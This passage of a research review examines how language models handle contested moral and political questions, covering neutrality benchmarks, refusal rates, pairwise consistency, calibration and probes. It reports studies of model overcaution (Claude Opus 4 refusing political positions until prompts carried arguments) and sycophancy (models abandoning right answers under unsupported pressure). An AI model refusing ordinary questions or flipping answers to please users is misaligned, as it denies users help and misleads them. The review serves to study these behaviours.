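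Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, found that large and small models rarely declared neutrality on a set of public issues, including nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. He picked issues that divide people within the same political camp and on which reasonable people could take either side. Models answered on a five-point scale between two opposing positions. They may have avoided the midpoint because it stood for indifference. Someone who is torn over nuclear power isn't indifferent to it, and the scale had no separate answer for being unsure.

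Nikolaev presented the positions in both orders and found that models were often incoherent, so some of their apparent stances were probably effects of the format. Where models did take stances, they agreed closely with one another. Those answers are therefore unlikely to be pure noise, but the agreement doesn't show that the models were confident or right, since they learn from much of the same text.

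A model that often picks the neutral option may still lean one way when it does choose. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that models used a neutral option when given one, but adding it rarely shifted the measured preferences by more than five percentage points. How often a model abstained also poorly predicted how biased its other answers were. The same could be true of moral questions, in which case counting a model's neutral answers would reveal little about its views.

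### Neutral in one role, decisive in another

Radharapu and colleagues also had the models act as judges. A model read two short essays, one for each side of a question, and either compared them or scored them separately. In a third setup, it judged a three-round debate between two copies of itself. Ties and equal scores counted as neutral. The table shows the change in the share of neutral answers on moral dilemmas, in percentage points, compared with answering directly.

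| Model | Comparing essays | Scoring essays separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −45 | +13 | −57 |
| GPT-4o | −54 | −42 | −53 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | −34 | −4 | −30 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | −58 | −28 | −3 |
| Mistral (7B) | −69 | −58 | −67 |

Radharapu and colleagues suggest that training may have created only "a facade of neutrality", which disappears when a model does anything other than answer a user. This would matter because developers use models as judges when training other models. If the judge rates answers on one side of a contested question higher, the new model could learn to favor that side too.

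But a judge can think one essay is better without agreeing with it. A philosophy teacher who is undecided about euthanasia will still rarely give two essays on it the same mark. Radharapu and colleagues report that the judges paid more attention to reasoning and presentation than to the essay's position. The near-zero and positive changes in the middle column fit this, since separate scores are more likely to match when both essays are competent.

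The researchers also argue that judges bring a fixed stance to a debate, because swapping the debaters made little difference to how often a judge declared a tie. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 (8B) in 62% to 65%, whichever model was debating. These figures show that each judge has its own threshold for calling a tie, but showing a fixed moral stance would also require evidence that the same side kept winning.

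### Refusals that disappear

In Triedman and Shmatikov's study, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position far more often than the other models, which refused 0.2% of the time on average. On 19 of the 107 issues, it refused in more than 30% of its answers. The rate was 83% on gun control, 74% on reparations for slavery and 38% on legalizing abortion.

Opus 4 stopped refusing when Triedman and Shmatikov put arguments about the issue into the prompt, even when they included equal numbers of arguments for each side. Balanced arguments give an undecided reader little reason to pick a side, so the refusals probably had more to do with the form of the request than with the model's confidence. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic deliberately trained the model not to answer questions about its political views. If so, the training covered direct questions but not questions accompanied by text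 about the issue, which is roughly what a chatbot receives after searching the web.

When models took sides, their positions weren't necessarily stable either. When the prompt contained only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, the largest Llama model opposed the law every time. Adding one paragraph in the law's favour cut its opposition to 7% of responses. Repeated sampling with the first prompt would have rated the model as certain, even though one more paragraph was enough to reverse its answer.

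A refusal can also be a response to possible harm. Anthropic reports on its alignment research blog that models refused more often in scenarios involving a risk of child grooming than in its other test scenarios. Those refusals don't suggest that the models treat grooming as a difficult moral question. Researchers who count refusals on contested topics also need to rule out possible harm as the reason for them.

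### Arguing for whichever side the user names

A model that doesn't hedge can still avoid committing to a view, by arguing for whatever the user asks it to believe. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tested this with about 115,000 pairs of prompts based on Wikipedia's accounts of controversies. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development.

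Another model then rates the two answers from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement), and the average rating $\bar{s}$ becomes a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{PAC} = \frac{100\,(\bar{s}+2)}{4}.$$

Pairwise alignment consistency (PAC) measures whether a model responds consistently to two prompts that request opposite sides of an issue. A model that condemns sweatshops both times scores 100, and one that argues each side as requested scores 0. Refusing both prompts also scores 100, and refusing only one scores 50. Two neutral answers also count as consistent. A high score could therefore come from a firm view, reticence or false balance.

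| Model | Consistency score | Refused both | Refused one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.8 | 15.1% | 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 42.9 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 19.5 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Air, base model | 7.4 | 0.00% | 0.3% |

Gupta and colleagues say that refusals drive much of the variation between models, but their figures don't support this for Claude's lead. If $x$ is Claude Sonnet 4's average score on the 88.9% of pairs where it refused neither prompt, then

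$$68.3 = 2.4 + 0.5 \times 8.7 + 0.889x,$$

so $x$ is about 69. The same calculation gives about 71 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Taking out the refusals hardly changes either score, and both remain far above GPT-5's.

Sonnet 4 also said it had too little information in 24% of its answers, which is reasonable for some of the more obscure controversies on Wikipedia. In 15% of pairs, it said so both times. Even if all those pairs received full marks, its remaining answers would average about 63. In the January 2026 revision of the study, Gupta and colleagues again found high consistency only in Claude models, with rates from about 10% to about 80%.

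A low score doesn't show that a model has no view. Many people could write a good essay for either side of the sweatshop debate, whatever they believe themselves. The prompts ask the model to "explain why you believe" a position, so arguing both sides is a little misleading, but a model may reasonably treat this as a writing exercise. Low scores are more worrying when users sincerely ask leading questions and the model tells them they are right.

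Tests of political even-handedness penalize some behaviour that VAL-Bench rewards. *Clash of Languages* (2026) gave models paired requests for opposite sides of an issue and checked whether they helped equally with both. Failures included listing the requested arguments and then rebutting each one, or replacing them with a balanced overview. About 14.5% of results failed when a Gemini model graded them. Fewer failed with an OpenAI grader, because it accepted any pair in which both answers had substantial content. A model that argued against sweatshops and declined to defend them would fail this test, but VAL-Bench would give it at least half marks.

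The even-handedness test is useful because hedging can favour a side. If a model gives one user a clear case for gun control and gives another a case against it that is full of disclaimers, each answer might look acceptable on its own, and a reader would see the imbalance only by comparing them.

### What developers ask for

Developers' written policies explain some of these differences. Anthropic trains its models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), a document about how they should behave. *Claude's Constitution* states that Claude should hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical positions and be reticent about its own opinions on hot-button political and social issues. It also warns against hedging everything and refusing whenever in doubt, and treats unhelpful answers as having real downsides.

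These instructions are compatible, but together they make Claude's confidence hard to observe. A model that followed them would give a tentative opinion on some ethical questions and decline to give one on abortion, even if it was equally confident about both. Without known correct answers to compare against, "calibrated" may mean little more than avoiding extreme confidence in any one moral theory.

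The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, contained similar instructions. By default, models were to take an objective point of view and, on most moral questions, describe the relevant perspectives without adopting one. But they were to say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights are wrong.

A chatbot that stays neutral on contested moral issues needs an exception for clear wrongs, because neutrality on genocide would be appalling. But people can still disagree about which issues the exception covers. Many opponents of abortion think it violates the most fundamental right there is, and many supporters of abortion rights think the same of banning it. Treating abortion as contested and slavery as clearly wrong is itself a moral judgment, though one that most people would accept.

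A policy also describes only the behaviour the developer wants. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. Claude Opus 4 came out before the document, so its refusals reflect earlier training.

### The case for neutrality

The best evidence that people want balanced answers comes from Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They chose 20 American policy issues, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty, on which opinion is closely divided and people disagree mainly about values. Each of 7,434 people stated their position on four issues and rated one AI answer on each. The prompts came from Reddit posts, many of them angry or one-sided.

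They call an answer neutral if both sides approve of it equally and as much as possible. To find it, they first discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. From the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Approval runs from 0 to 1, and raters give it by responding to the statement "I approve of this AI response", where a neutral rating counts as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75.

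| Answer | Approval, more conservative side | Approval, more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two-sided answer scored only about 0.06 lower than an answer that took the reader's own side, and the two sides approved of it almost equally. It was the most neutral answer, by this definition, on 60% of the issues. The format didn't guarantee equal approval, since one side could have trusted AI less or thought its own arguments were presented badly.

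Stray and colleagues think a society benefits from some sources of information that people on both sides trust. This argument is especially strong for chatbots, because millions of people who disagree with one another use the same model. Users also can't easily tell which of a model's opinions came from good arguments and which from accidents of training. A model that sets out both cases well helps users reason about the question, whichever side is right.

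High approval doesn't show that an answer is fair or true, though. If Stray and colleagues' method had been used in the slaveholding society described earlier, the free citizens might have broadly approved of a paragraph for slavery followed by one against it. Stray and colleagues mention that one could instead aim for approval in proportion to the size of each side. With a 95/5 split, that would favour the majority's answer, so it would share the agreement standard's weakness when the majority is wrong.

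They also found that two-sided answers can stop seeming neutral to some people. On abortion, the more conservative side's approval fell by 26 points when the model presented both sides instead of arguing for theirs. Stray and colleagues attribute drops like this to people objecting to hearing the other side at all. Someone who thinks abortion is killing may see even a fair-minded case for it as a defence of murder.

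### The case against neutrality

Opponents of neutrality argue that it usually contains an unacknowledged moral position. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) audited Delphi, an early research model that gave moral verdicts, on controversial American issues. It asks what a neutral position on climate change would be, and argues that apparent neutrality tends to make dominant views look normal. It proposes letting users choose between openly described ethical settings. This would make the assumptions visible, but many users would presumably pick the setting that agrees with them.

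*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) accepts that complete neutrality is unattainable but argues that models should still approximate it, since neutrality can be a matter of degree. This seems right. A model has to make some judgment about which views to include, but it can still describe those views in terms their supporters would recognize.

The harder objection concerns questions where one side is clearly wrong. If a user asks whether slavery was wrong and the model gives each side a paragraph, the answer misleads the user about how strong the two cases are, even if every sentence is accurate. Declining to answer would be nearly as bad, because it suggests that the question is open. Radharapu and colleagues also accept that disagreement alone isn't enough reason for a model to stay neutral.

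The case for neutrality therefore depends on which of the four behaviours a model adopts. Reporting disagreement accurately is hard to object to, and a model can do it while still giving a verdict. Reticence is defensible on abortion, where a company has good reason not to press one view on millions of people. Claiming that both sides are equally good is hard to defend as a default, because the claim sounds modest but is itself a contested moral view.

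### False balance where people mostly agree

There is little evidence on how often models hedge when nearly everyone agrees. The No-Consensus Benchmark can't provide it, because it excludes such questions by design. For example, where human answers were available, it generally dropped items on which more than 70% of people gave the same answer. A model that replied "debatable" to everything, including whether torturing someone for fun is wrong, would get a perfect neutrality score on the benchmark.

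Most models preferred the commonsense action in the clear MoralChoice scenarios, and Russo and colleagues found that models' verdicts came close to people's on Reddit dilemmas where commenters nearly all agreed. This is some evidence against widespread false balance. However, both studies made models pick one of two answers, so they couldn't detect the kind of balanced reply a chatbot might give a user. Russo and colleagues also collected a short explanation with each verdict, and searching those explanations for both-sides language would be an easy next step.

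VAL-Bench covers a few such questions by accident. Its most widely known issues include segregated schools in the nineteenth-century United States, which hardly anyone now defends, and the legal rights of fetuses, which are still contested. This group makes up 0.84% of the test set, or roughly 96 pairs of prompts, and Gupta and colleagues don't separate the settled issues from the contested ones. Models were generally more consistent on better-known issues, but they also refused more often.

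The closest evidence of false balance in free text is the comparison with a relationship forum described earlier, where models were cautious even when at least 70% of comments urged the writer to leave. However, the commenters were self-selected, and 70% is not a consensus. Some of Stray and colleagues' participants also complained of false balance, including one who insisted that there are no two sides to school vouchers. But American opinion on vouchers is closely divided, so this complaint is better evidence of the participant's certainty than of an error by the model.

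A proper test would mix contested questions with questions on which surveys find near-agreement, let models answer freely, and sort the answers into the four behaviours. Suppose one model calls 90% of the contested questions and 5% of the settled ones debatable, while another calls 90% of both debatable. The No-Consensus Benchmark would score them the same, but only the second regularly shows false balance. When a model gives a reticent answer, researchers would also need to ask a follow-up question, such as how confident it is in the view it declined to give, though a model trained to be reticent may decline to answer that too.

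## Factual and moral confidence compared in the same models

Most of the studies described so far tested models on either facts or moral questions, so they can't show whether the two kinds of confidence are related. The largest experiment to cover both is Kim and Flanigan's *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, from June 2026. Under social pressure, the models changed wrong factual answers more readily than right ones, but they changed "right" and "wrong" moral answers equally often. The moral result may not be evidence against transfer, because the answer key for those questions matched the models' answers about as often as chance would, and an uninformative key would produce this result however good the models were.

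### Pushing models towards and away from the key

Kim and Flanigan took 500 factual questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU. They took 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS, a set of short scenarios labelled by, for example, whether an act is wrong or an excuse is reasonable. They turned every question into a choice between Option A and Option B. After recording a model's first answer, they asked again, claiming in a note at the top, without giving reasons, that experts or most respondents favoured a particular option.

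Half of the notes favoured the option listed as correct in the key, and half favoured the other one. The notes also varied in source (experts or a majority) and in strength of wording (three levels), and each was tested with three system prompts. This gave 36 versions of each question and a total of 972,000 responses from nine models.

The *harmful compliance rate* (HCR) is the share of a model's right answers that it abandons after a note favouring a wrong one. The *beneficial compliance rate* (BCR) is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects after a note favouring the right one. A BCR/HCR ratio above 1 means that the model switches more often when it should than when it should not. The table shows results for the strongest notes and the ordinary system prompt, with the models in order of factual accuracy.

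| Model | Accuracy, facts | HCR, facts | Ratio, facts | Accuracy, morals | HCR, morals | Ratio, morals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 6.4% | 3.26 | 48.6% | 13.1% | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 77.6% | 8.3% | 2.43 | 49.4% | 10.4% | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.3% | 33.4% | 1.43 | 47.9% | 68.2% | 0.92 |
| Mistral (24B) | 74.3% | 25.1% | 2.25 | 49.8% | 45.6% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 72.8% | 26.6% | 0.85 | 49.7% | 36.0% | 1.12 |
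| Qwen3 (14B) | 71.2% | 29.3% | 0.75 | 50.1% | 43.4% | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 64.2% | 47.1% | 1.32 | 50.3% | 38.2% | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 57.8% | 42.4% | 0.97 | 52.1% | 67.9% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 53.0% | 67.9% | 1.05 | 53.4% | 11.5% | 1.11 |
| Mean | 69.1% | 31.8% | 1.58 | 50.3% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

The more accurate models tended to have higher ratios on facts, but every ratio on morals was close to 1. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models respond to moral pressure regardless of its direction, and that greater capability doesn't help.

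The factual side of this contrast is weaker than the average ratio of 1.58 suggests. That figure is the mean of nine ratios, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 (70B) and Mistral account for most of the excess over 1. Dividing the average BCR (40.2%) by the average HCR gives only 1.26. Three models had factual ratios below 1, so they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. The difference between the factual and moral ratios is barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.049). Kim and Flanigan write that moral HCR exceeded factual HCR in all nine models, but their figures show this in only seven.

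Even with a perfect answer key, the ratio wouldn't measure calibration. A model that reports 80% confidence on every question, gets 80% right and abandons its answers at random is perfectly calibrated, but its ratio is 1. To get a high ratio, a model must abandon its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The ratio is therefore closer to AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, than to expected calibration error (ECE).

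### What a meaningless key would produce

HCR and BCR both come from the same situation, in which a model has given an answer and a note contradicts it. The only difference is whether the key marks the first answer as right. Let $f$ be the probability that the model abandons its first answer to a given question after such a note, and let $M$ be 1 if that answer matches the key and 0 if not. Then

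$$\text{HCR} = \mathbb{E}[f \mid M=1], \qquad \text{BCR} = \mathbb{E}[f \mid M=0].$$

If the key carries no information about the model's answers or how firmly it holds them, $M$ is independent of $f$. Both rates then equal $\mathbb{E}[f]$ in expectation, and the ratio should be close to 1.

GPT-4o's factual results show how large this effect can be. It got 84.7% of the facts right, and abandoned 6.4% of its right answers and 20.9% of its wrong ones. Now suppose someone replaces the key with coin flips. The answers that match the new key are a random half of all its answers, so the new HCR is

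$$0.847 \times 6.4\% + 0.153 \times 20.9\% \approx 8.6\%.$$

The new BCR is also 8.6%, for the same reason. GPT-4o's ratio falls from 3.26 to 1, and its accuracy falls to 50%, although the model hasn't changed.

If the answer key were random, accuracy on 2,000 questions would fall between 47.8% and 52.2% about 95% of the time. Eight of the nine models are in that range, and the exception, at 53.4%, is the smallest. Accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that a key is meaningless, because a model could have consistent moral views that happen to agree with the key half the time, and it could hold the views that agree more firmly. But it would be strange for this to happen with all nine models.

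Kim and Flanigan tried to rule out ambiguous questions by looking only at those where at least seven models gave the same first answer. From the counts they report, this covers 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions, while independent guessing would produce that much agreement on only about 360. The models' answers to these questions matched the key 51.0% of the time, barely more than on the full set. On facts, the same selection raised accuracy from 69% to 78%. The models clearly shared some way of answering the moral questions, but it had almost nothing to do with the key.

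The other moral results don't help rule out a meaningless key. When Kim and Flanigan told models to ignore outside consensus, HCR fell from 37.1% to 16.3% and BCR from 36.8% to 17.2%. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer raised both to about 51%. They interpret the rates staying close together as a failure to restore a sense of direction, but no instruction could have separated the rates if the key were meaningless.

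### Is something wrong with the questions?

The ETHICS questions aren't meant to be hard. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced the dataset, reports that for three of the four parts Kim and Flanigan used, examples were kept only if at least four of five people agreed on the label. For the fourth, on virtues, all three raters had to agree. So human disagreement is a poor explanation for chance-level accuracy. This filter also means that the experiment hardly tests contested moral questions, even if the answer key is correct.

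Other researchers have got far better results from models on ETHICS or similar questions. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, given no worked examples, reached 94.6% accuracy on ETHICS with an ECE of 0.063. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, found that even the base version of Llama 3.1 (8B) got about 65% right on everyday moral judgments. They used a clear format in which the model judges whether a claim, such as "What I did was clearly wrong", is true or false.

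Two of Kim and Flanigan's own models did well on a Japanese counterpart to the dataset. *JETHICS* (2025) reports 94.3% for GPT-4o and 91.4% for GPT-4o mini on everyday moral judgments, after eight worked examples. If GPT-4o did equally well on the everyday quarter of Kim and Flanigan's questions, its accuracy $x$ on the rest would have to satisfy

$$0.25 \times 94.3\% + 0.75x = 48.6\%,$$

which gives about 33%. It would have to be much worse than chance on justice, duties and virtues. A problem with the questions or the key is easier to believe.

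Kim and Flanigan's appendix gives the wording of the notes and system prompts but no complete moral question, so it isn't clear how they turned a scenario and its label into two options. They may have swapped the options in half the questions, to balance the letters, without updating the answer key. Or the options may not have made clear what the model was judging, and the models defaulted to a particular letter. Either could produce the accuracy, the agreement between models and the ratio near 1.

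A similar format problem may have affected another study. When Sauter and Schirmer altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less consequentialist, its accuracy on the duty and justice parts of ETHICS stayed at exactly 49.7% and 50.1% at every setting shown, while its accuracy on other parts varied. The unchanged figures suggest that the model gave the same answer to every question in the duty and justice parts.

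Mistakes in an answer key matter for any study of confidence because, as Meyer and colleagues point out, a confident right answer with a wrong label looks exactly like overconfidence. They had to correct several trivia answers that a strict scoring rule had wrongly marked as false. Kim and Flanigan could settle the matter here by reporting accuracy for each part of ETHICS, counting how often each model chose each answer letter, and having a few people answer a hundred of the questions in the same format.

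### Answers that models were sure of

One comparison in the study doesn't depend on the moral key in the same way. Kim and Flanigan had token probabilities for seven models' first answers and sorted the answers by this measure of confidence.

| Probability of first answer | HCR, facts | HCR, morals |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 57.7% | 19.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 39.5% | 46.8% |
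| Above 0.9 | 19.3% | 41.2% |

Among answers with a probability above 0.9, misleading notes changed 41.2% of the moral ones and 19.3% of the factual ones. If the answer key for the moral questions is meaningless, the moral answers counted here are a random half of the confident ones, and the 41.2% still estimates how often models abandon a confident moral answer when a note contradicts it.

The factual figure depends on the answer key because it includes only right answers, and models may abandon wrong ones more readily. But this can hardly explain the whole gap. Even if the models abandoned every wrong answer, at least 27% of their confident factual answers would have to be wrong for the overall factual rate to reach 41.2%.

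The evidence for the gap has other weaknesses. Kim and Flanigan call this analysis exploratory, and a test on the six models that allowed the comparison gave a one-sided p-value of 0.078, or about 0.16 two-sided. The percentages also pool models that behave very differently. GPT-4o mini often gave way on moral questions, so it could account for much of the gap if it supplied many of the confident moral answers. Errors in the answer key would not undermine the comparison, but unclear options would, because a probability of 0.95 may then reflect a preference for a particular letter instead of a moral view, and giving way would not be very surprising.

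If the gap is real, it suggests that high token probabilities mean less on moral questions than on factual ones. A model that is truly 95% sure has odds of 19 to 1 in favour of its answer, so it should switch only if the note is more than 19 times as likely to appear when the answer is wrong as when it is right. An unexplained claim about experts is rarely evidence that strong. But models may also switch because they were trained to be agreeable, whatever their confidence.

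The cause might also be the difficulty of checking moral answers rather than their moral content. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that models tend to hold their ground when they can check a user's claim, and are more likely to follow the user when checking takes a lot of effort. Nobody can check a moral answer the way they can check a sum, but the same is true of many factual answers, such as what a little-known official said in 1912. A fair comparison would include factual questions that models can't verify either.

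### Does skill at science and mathematics carry over?

*MoReBench* (2025) compared moral reasoning with other abilities in the same models. Moral philosophy experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether a response identifies a particular person at risk or weighs two duties against each other. An AI judge checked how many criteria each model's reasoning met. Scores had little correlation (−0.25 to 0.22) with user preferences or with results on tests of mathematics, programming and general reasoning.

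These correlations are weak evidence that the abilities are separate. The benchmark's results cover only 14 models, so an observed correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.7. Length also affects the scores, since longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion. In three of the five model families, the smallest model scored highest. A stricter version of the score divides by length, but it may overcorrect, because reasoning that is four times as long must meet four times as many criteria to get the same score. For many commercial models, the judge saw only a summary of the reasoning.

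The benchmark doesn't measure confidence. Two models could list the same considerations and reach the same verdict, one with 60% confidence and the other with 99%. The mathematics and science tests measure accuracy, not calibration, so the lack of correlation is weak evidence about whether calibration transfers.

The criteria could still help researchers judge whether a model's moral confidence is justified. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions about the same dilemmas, and the two sets of arguments had nearly equal average scores (0.53 and 0.55). Researchers could therefore check whether a model is more confident when its reasoning is better, without deciding which verdict is right.

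### Truth signals inside models

If one internal mechanism produces both factual and moral confidence, a probe trained on facts might also work on moral statements. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and moral judgments. The moral judgments were short items from ETHICS followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". In Llama 3.3 (70B), probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, including probes trained on facts and tested on moral judgments, and the reverse.

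This is the most direct evidence here that factual and moral judgments have something in common. However, the moral items were again ones on which people agree. A signal that identifies which sentence sounds right after "I told the jury the correct information" may not help with a contested question like euthanasia. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than belief. If so, the shared signal may only reflect what people usually write.

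A shared signal also needn't influence what a model says. Ying and colleagues identified one direction in the model's internal activity that was shared across all their kinds of data, and other directions that were specific to one kind. They altered a smaller Llama model's activity along each direction while it answered factual questions. Most of the specific directions slightly improved its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the shared direction made it slightly worse. They didn't repeat this on moral questions, so it is still unknown whether a shared signal affects moral confidence.

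In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained separate probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial examples. They then applied the probes to both uncontroversial and contested statements while Llama 3.1 (8B) played an American liberal or conservative. The readings for uncontroversial statements were mostly the same in both roles. But for controversial actions that they expected conservatives to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% in the liberal role, depending on the probe, and between 67% and 97% in the conservative role.

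Probe readings also differed between the two roles for contested factual claims, such as those about climate change and election fraud, so the instability seems to come at least partly from controversy rather than from moral content itself. It may be harmless, since a model playing a conservative should be able to represent what a conservative thinks. But it means that a probe reading on abortion doesn't measure a degree of confidence that stays the same in every context.

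Moral judgments may have more in common with other judgments about what one should do than with factual judgments. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga and Yu, 2026) found that, in all 14 models, the components that change a model's answer to moral prompts were also used for every other kind of normative judgment tested. The paper didn't compare these with factual judgments, but its result suggests that questions about what a written set of rules allows would be a useful control, because they concern conduct but have an answer key.

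### A direct test of transfer

A direct test would measure calibration error on factual and moral questions in the same models. Since controversy could be mistaken for moral content, it needs four groups of questions:

| | Settled | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | The boiling point of water | A disputed claim with a reliable answer, such as a popular misconception |
| Moral | Whether to kick a dog for fun | Whether euthanasia is wrong |

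Let $E$ be the average calibration error in a group. The effect of moral content, beyond that of controversy, is then

$$(E_{\text{moral, contested}} - E_{\text{moral, settled}}) - (E_{\text{factual, contested}} - E_{\text{factual, settled}}).$$

The researchers should match the questions for length, format and how evenly people divide on them. The moral questions should state the relevant facts, so that better factual knowledge gives no advantage. Each model should give its confidence in the same way on all four groups. Every question should be asked in both answer orders and several wordings, with "neither is better" among the options. If GPT-4o gets only half of the settled moral questions right, the researchers should check those questions for flaws before drawing conclusions about the model.

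The hardest choice is the reference standard for moral answers. Settled moral questions can be scored against a near-unanimous human verdict, but contested ones have no such verdict. If researchers use human agreement as the standard, they should declare this in advance and score factual answers both against the truth and against the share of people who give each answer. If models' moral error correlates with the second factual score but not the first, then what carries over between the two domains would be knowledge of public opinion, not an ability to judge how likely an answer is to be true.

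With those scores, the researchers could correlate factual and moral error across models. Nine models would be too few, because even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant. With 30 models, a correlation above about 0.36 would be significant, though models from the same family resemble each other and count for less than independent ones. Recording whether each model is overconfident or underconfident would also help, because ECE does not distinguish the two.

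Comparing each model before and after post-training would remove many of the differences between models. Post-training worsened factual calibration in all six open models described earlier, but by very different amounts. Researchers could measure moral error in the same six pairs and see whether it rose most where factual error did. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives reason to expect some change in moral error. It reports that internal directions for moral concepts form while a model learns to predict text, and that post-training partly rewires them.

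If the two errors did rise together, post-training might have made answers on every subject more extreme. The researchers could check this with temperature scaling by fitting $T$ on the factual questions, applying it to the moral ones, and measuring how much moral error remains. If little remained, general overconfidence would explain most of the link. A large remaining error would mean that the moral answers have a problem that factual calibration doesn't fix.

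## Training models to express fitting moral confidence

Developers can train a model to report its confidence better by rewarding good reports, but they need an outcome to score each report against. Damani and colleagues trained calibration on factual questions, where the outcome was whether the model's answer matched an answer key. Contested moral questions have no answer key, so a training method for them has to score reports against something else.

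The same problem comes up outside ethics. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a penalty for the gap between a model's confidence and whether its answer is correct, but notes that open-ended questions usually lack correct answers. It suggests using a model's agreement with itself, or disagreement among several models, as a substitute. The penalty also uses the unsquared gap, which isn't a proper scoring rule.

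Self-agreement would be a poor basis for confidence on moral questions. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, GPT-4.1 almost always repeated its verdict when asked again, but often changed it when the instructions were moved. Training it to report its self-agreement as confidence would teach it to report near certainty. Rewarding a match between confidence and correctness is not enough either. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) warns that a calibration reward with no separate term for correctness can favour scattered, mostly wrong answers early in training and later cause the model to collapse onto a single answer.

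A judge model could supply the missing verdict. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) rewards each answer according to the probability a judge model gives that it is right. Over 100 training steps, this reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy, so on average it didn't over-reward wrong answers. But the researchers could only see this because they had an answer key, and without one, a judge of moral answers could drift unnoticed.

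### Human disagreement as the outcome

The most developed substitute is the share of people who give each answer. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested their method, Disagreement Perception and Uncertainty Alignment (DPUA), on whether a reply is sarcastic, whether a text is positive or negative, and whether a post is offensive. None of these is an ethical question, though offensiveness comes close.

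Three to six people had labelled each text. If $h$ is the share who gave the positive label (such as "offensive"), the agreement score is

$$C = \max(h,\, 1-h),$$

which runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. For each text, the model gives a label, a short rationale and a confidence between 50% and 100%.

In the first phase, the model learns from worked examples. GPT-4o wrote the rationales after seeing how people had voted, and included reasons why some might disagree. The training loss gives the label a weight of $C - 0.4$, so the label of a unanimous text counts three times as much as the label of one that split people 60/40. The rationale's weight is instead five times as large for the 60/40 text. This weighting is meant to teach the model labels mainly from clear cases and the sources of disagreement mainly from close ones.

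The second phase is reinforcement learning. The reward has one part for the rationale, which GPT-4o mini compares with the reference rationale, and one for the confidence:

$$R_{\text{cal}} = 1 - |m - h|.$$

Here $m$ is the probability that the model's answer gives to the positive label. In one post, someone asked why a mayor looked like "a Soy version of Justin Trudeau", and 60% of annotators called the post offensive. Before training, the model called it inoffensive with 95% confidence, so $m$ was 0.05 and the reward would have been 0.45. After training, the model called it offensive with 75% confidence, so $m$ was 0.75 and the reward was 0.85.

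This reward again uses the unsquared gap, but that does less harm here because the outcome is a share. If the model knew that 60% of annotators would say yes, its best report would be 60%. But it has to guess the share from the text, and with so few annotators the reward still favours some overconfidence. Suppose 90% of the population would call a certain kind of post offensive. Five random annotators will all call such a post offensive 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), so the median share is 100%. The average unsquared gap is smallest when the model reports this median, while the average squared gap would be smallest at the mean, 90%.

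The table shows the average gap $|m-h|$ for Qwen3 (8B) and the correlation between the model's shares and people's. "Labels only" means ordinary fine-tuning on the majority label.

| Task | Gap, untrained | Gap, labels only | Gap, DPUA | Correlation, untrained | Correlation, labels only | Correlation, DPUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Sentiment | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
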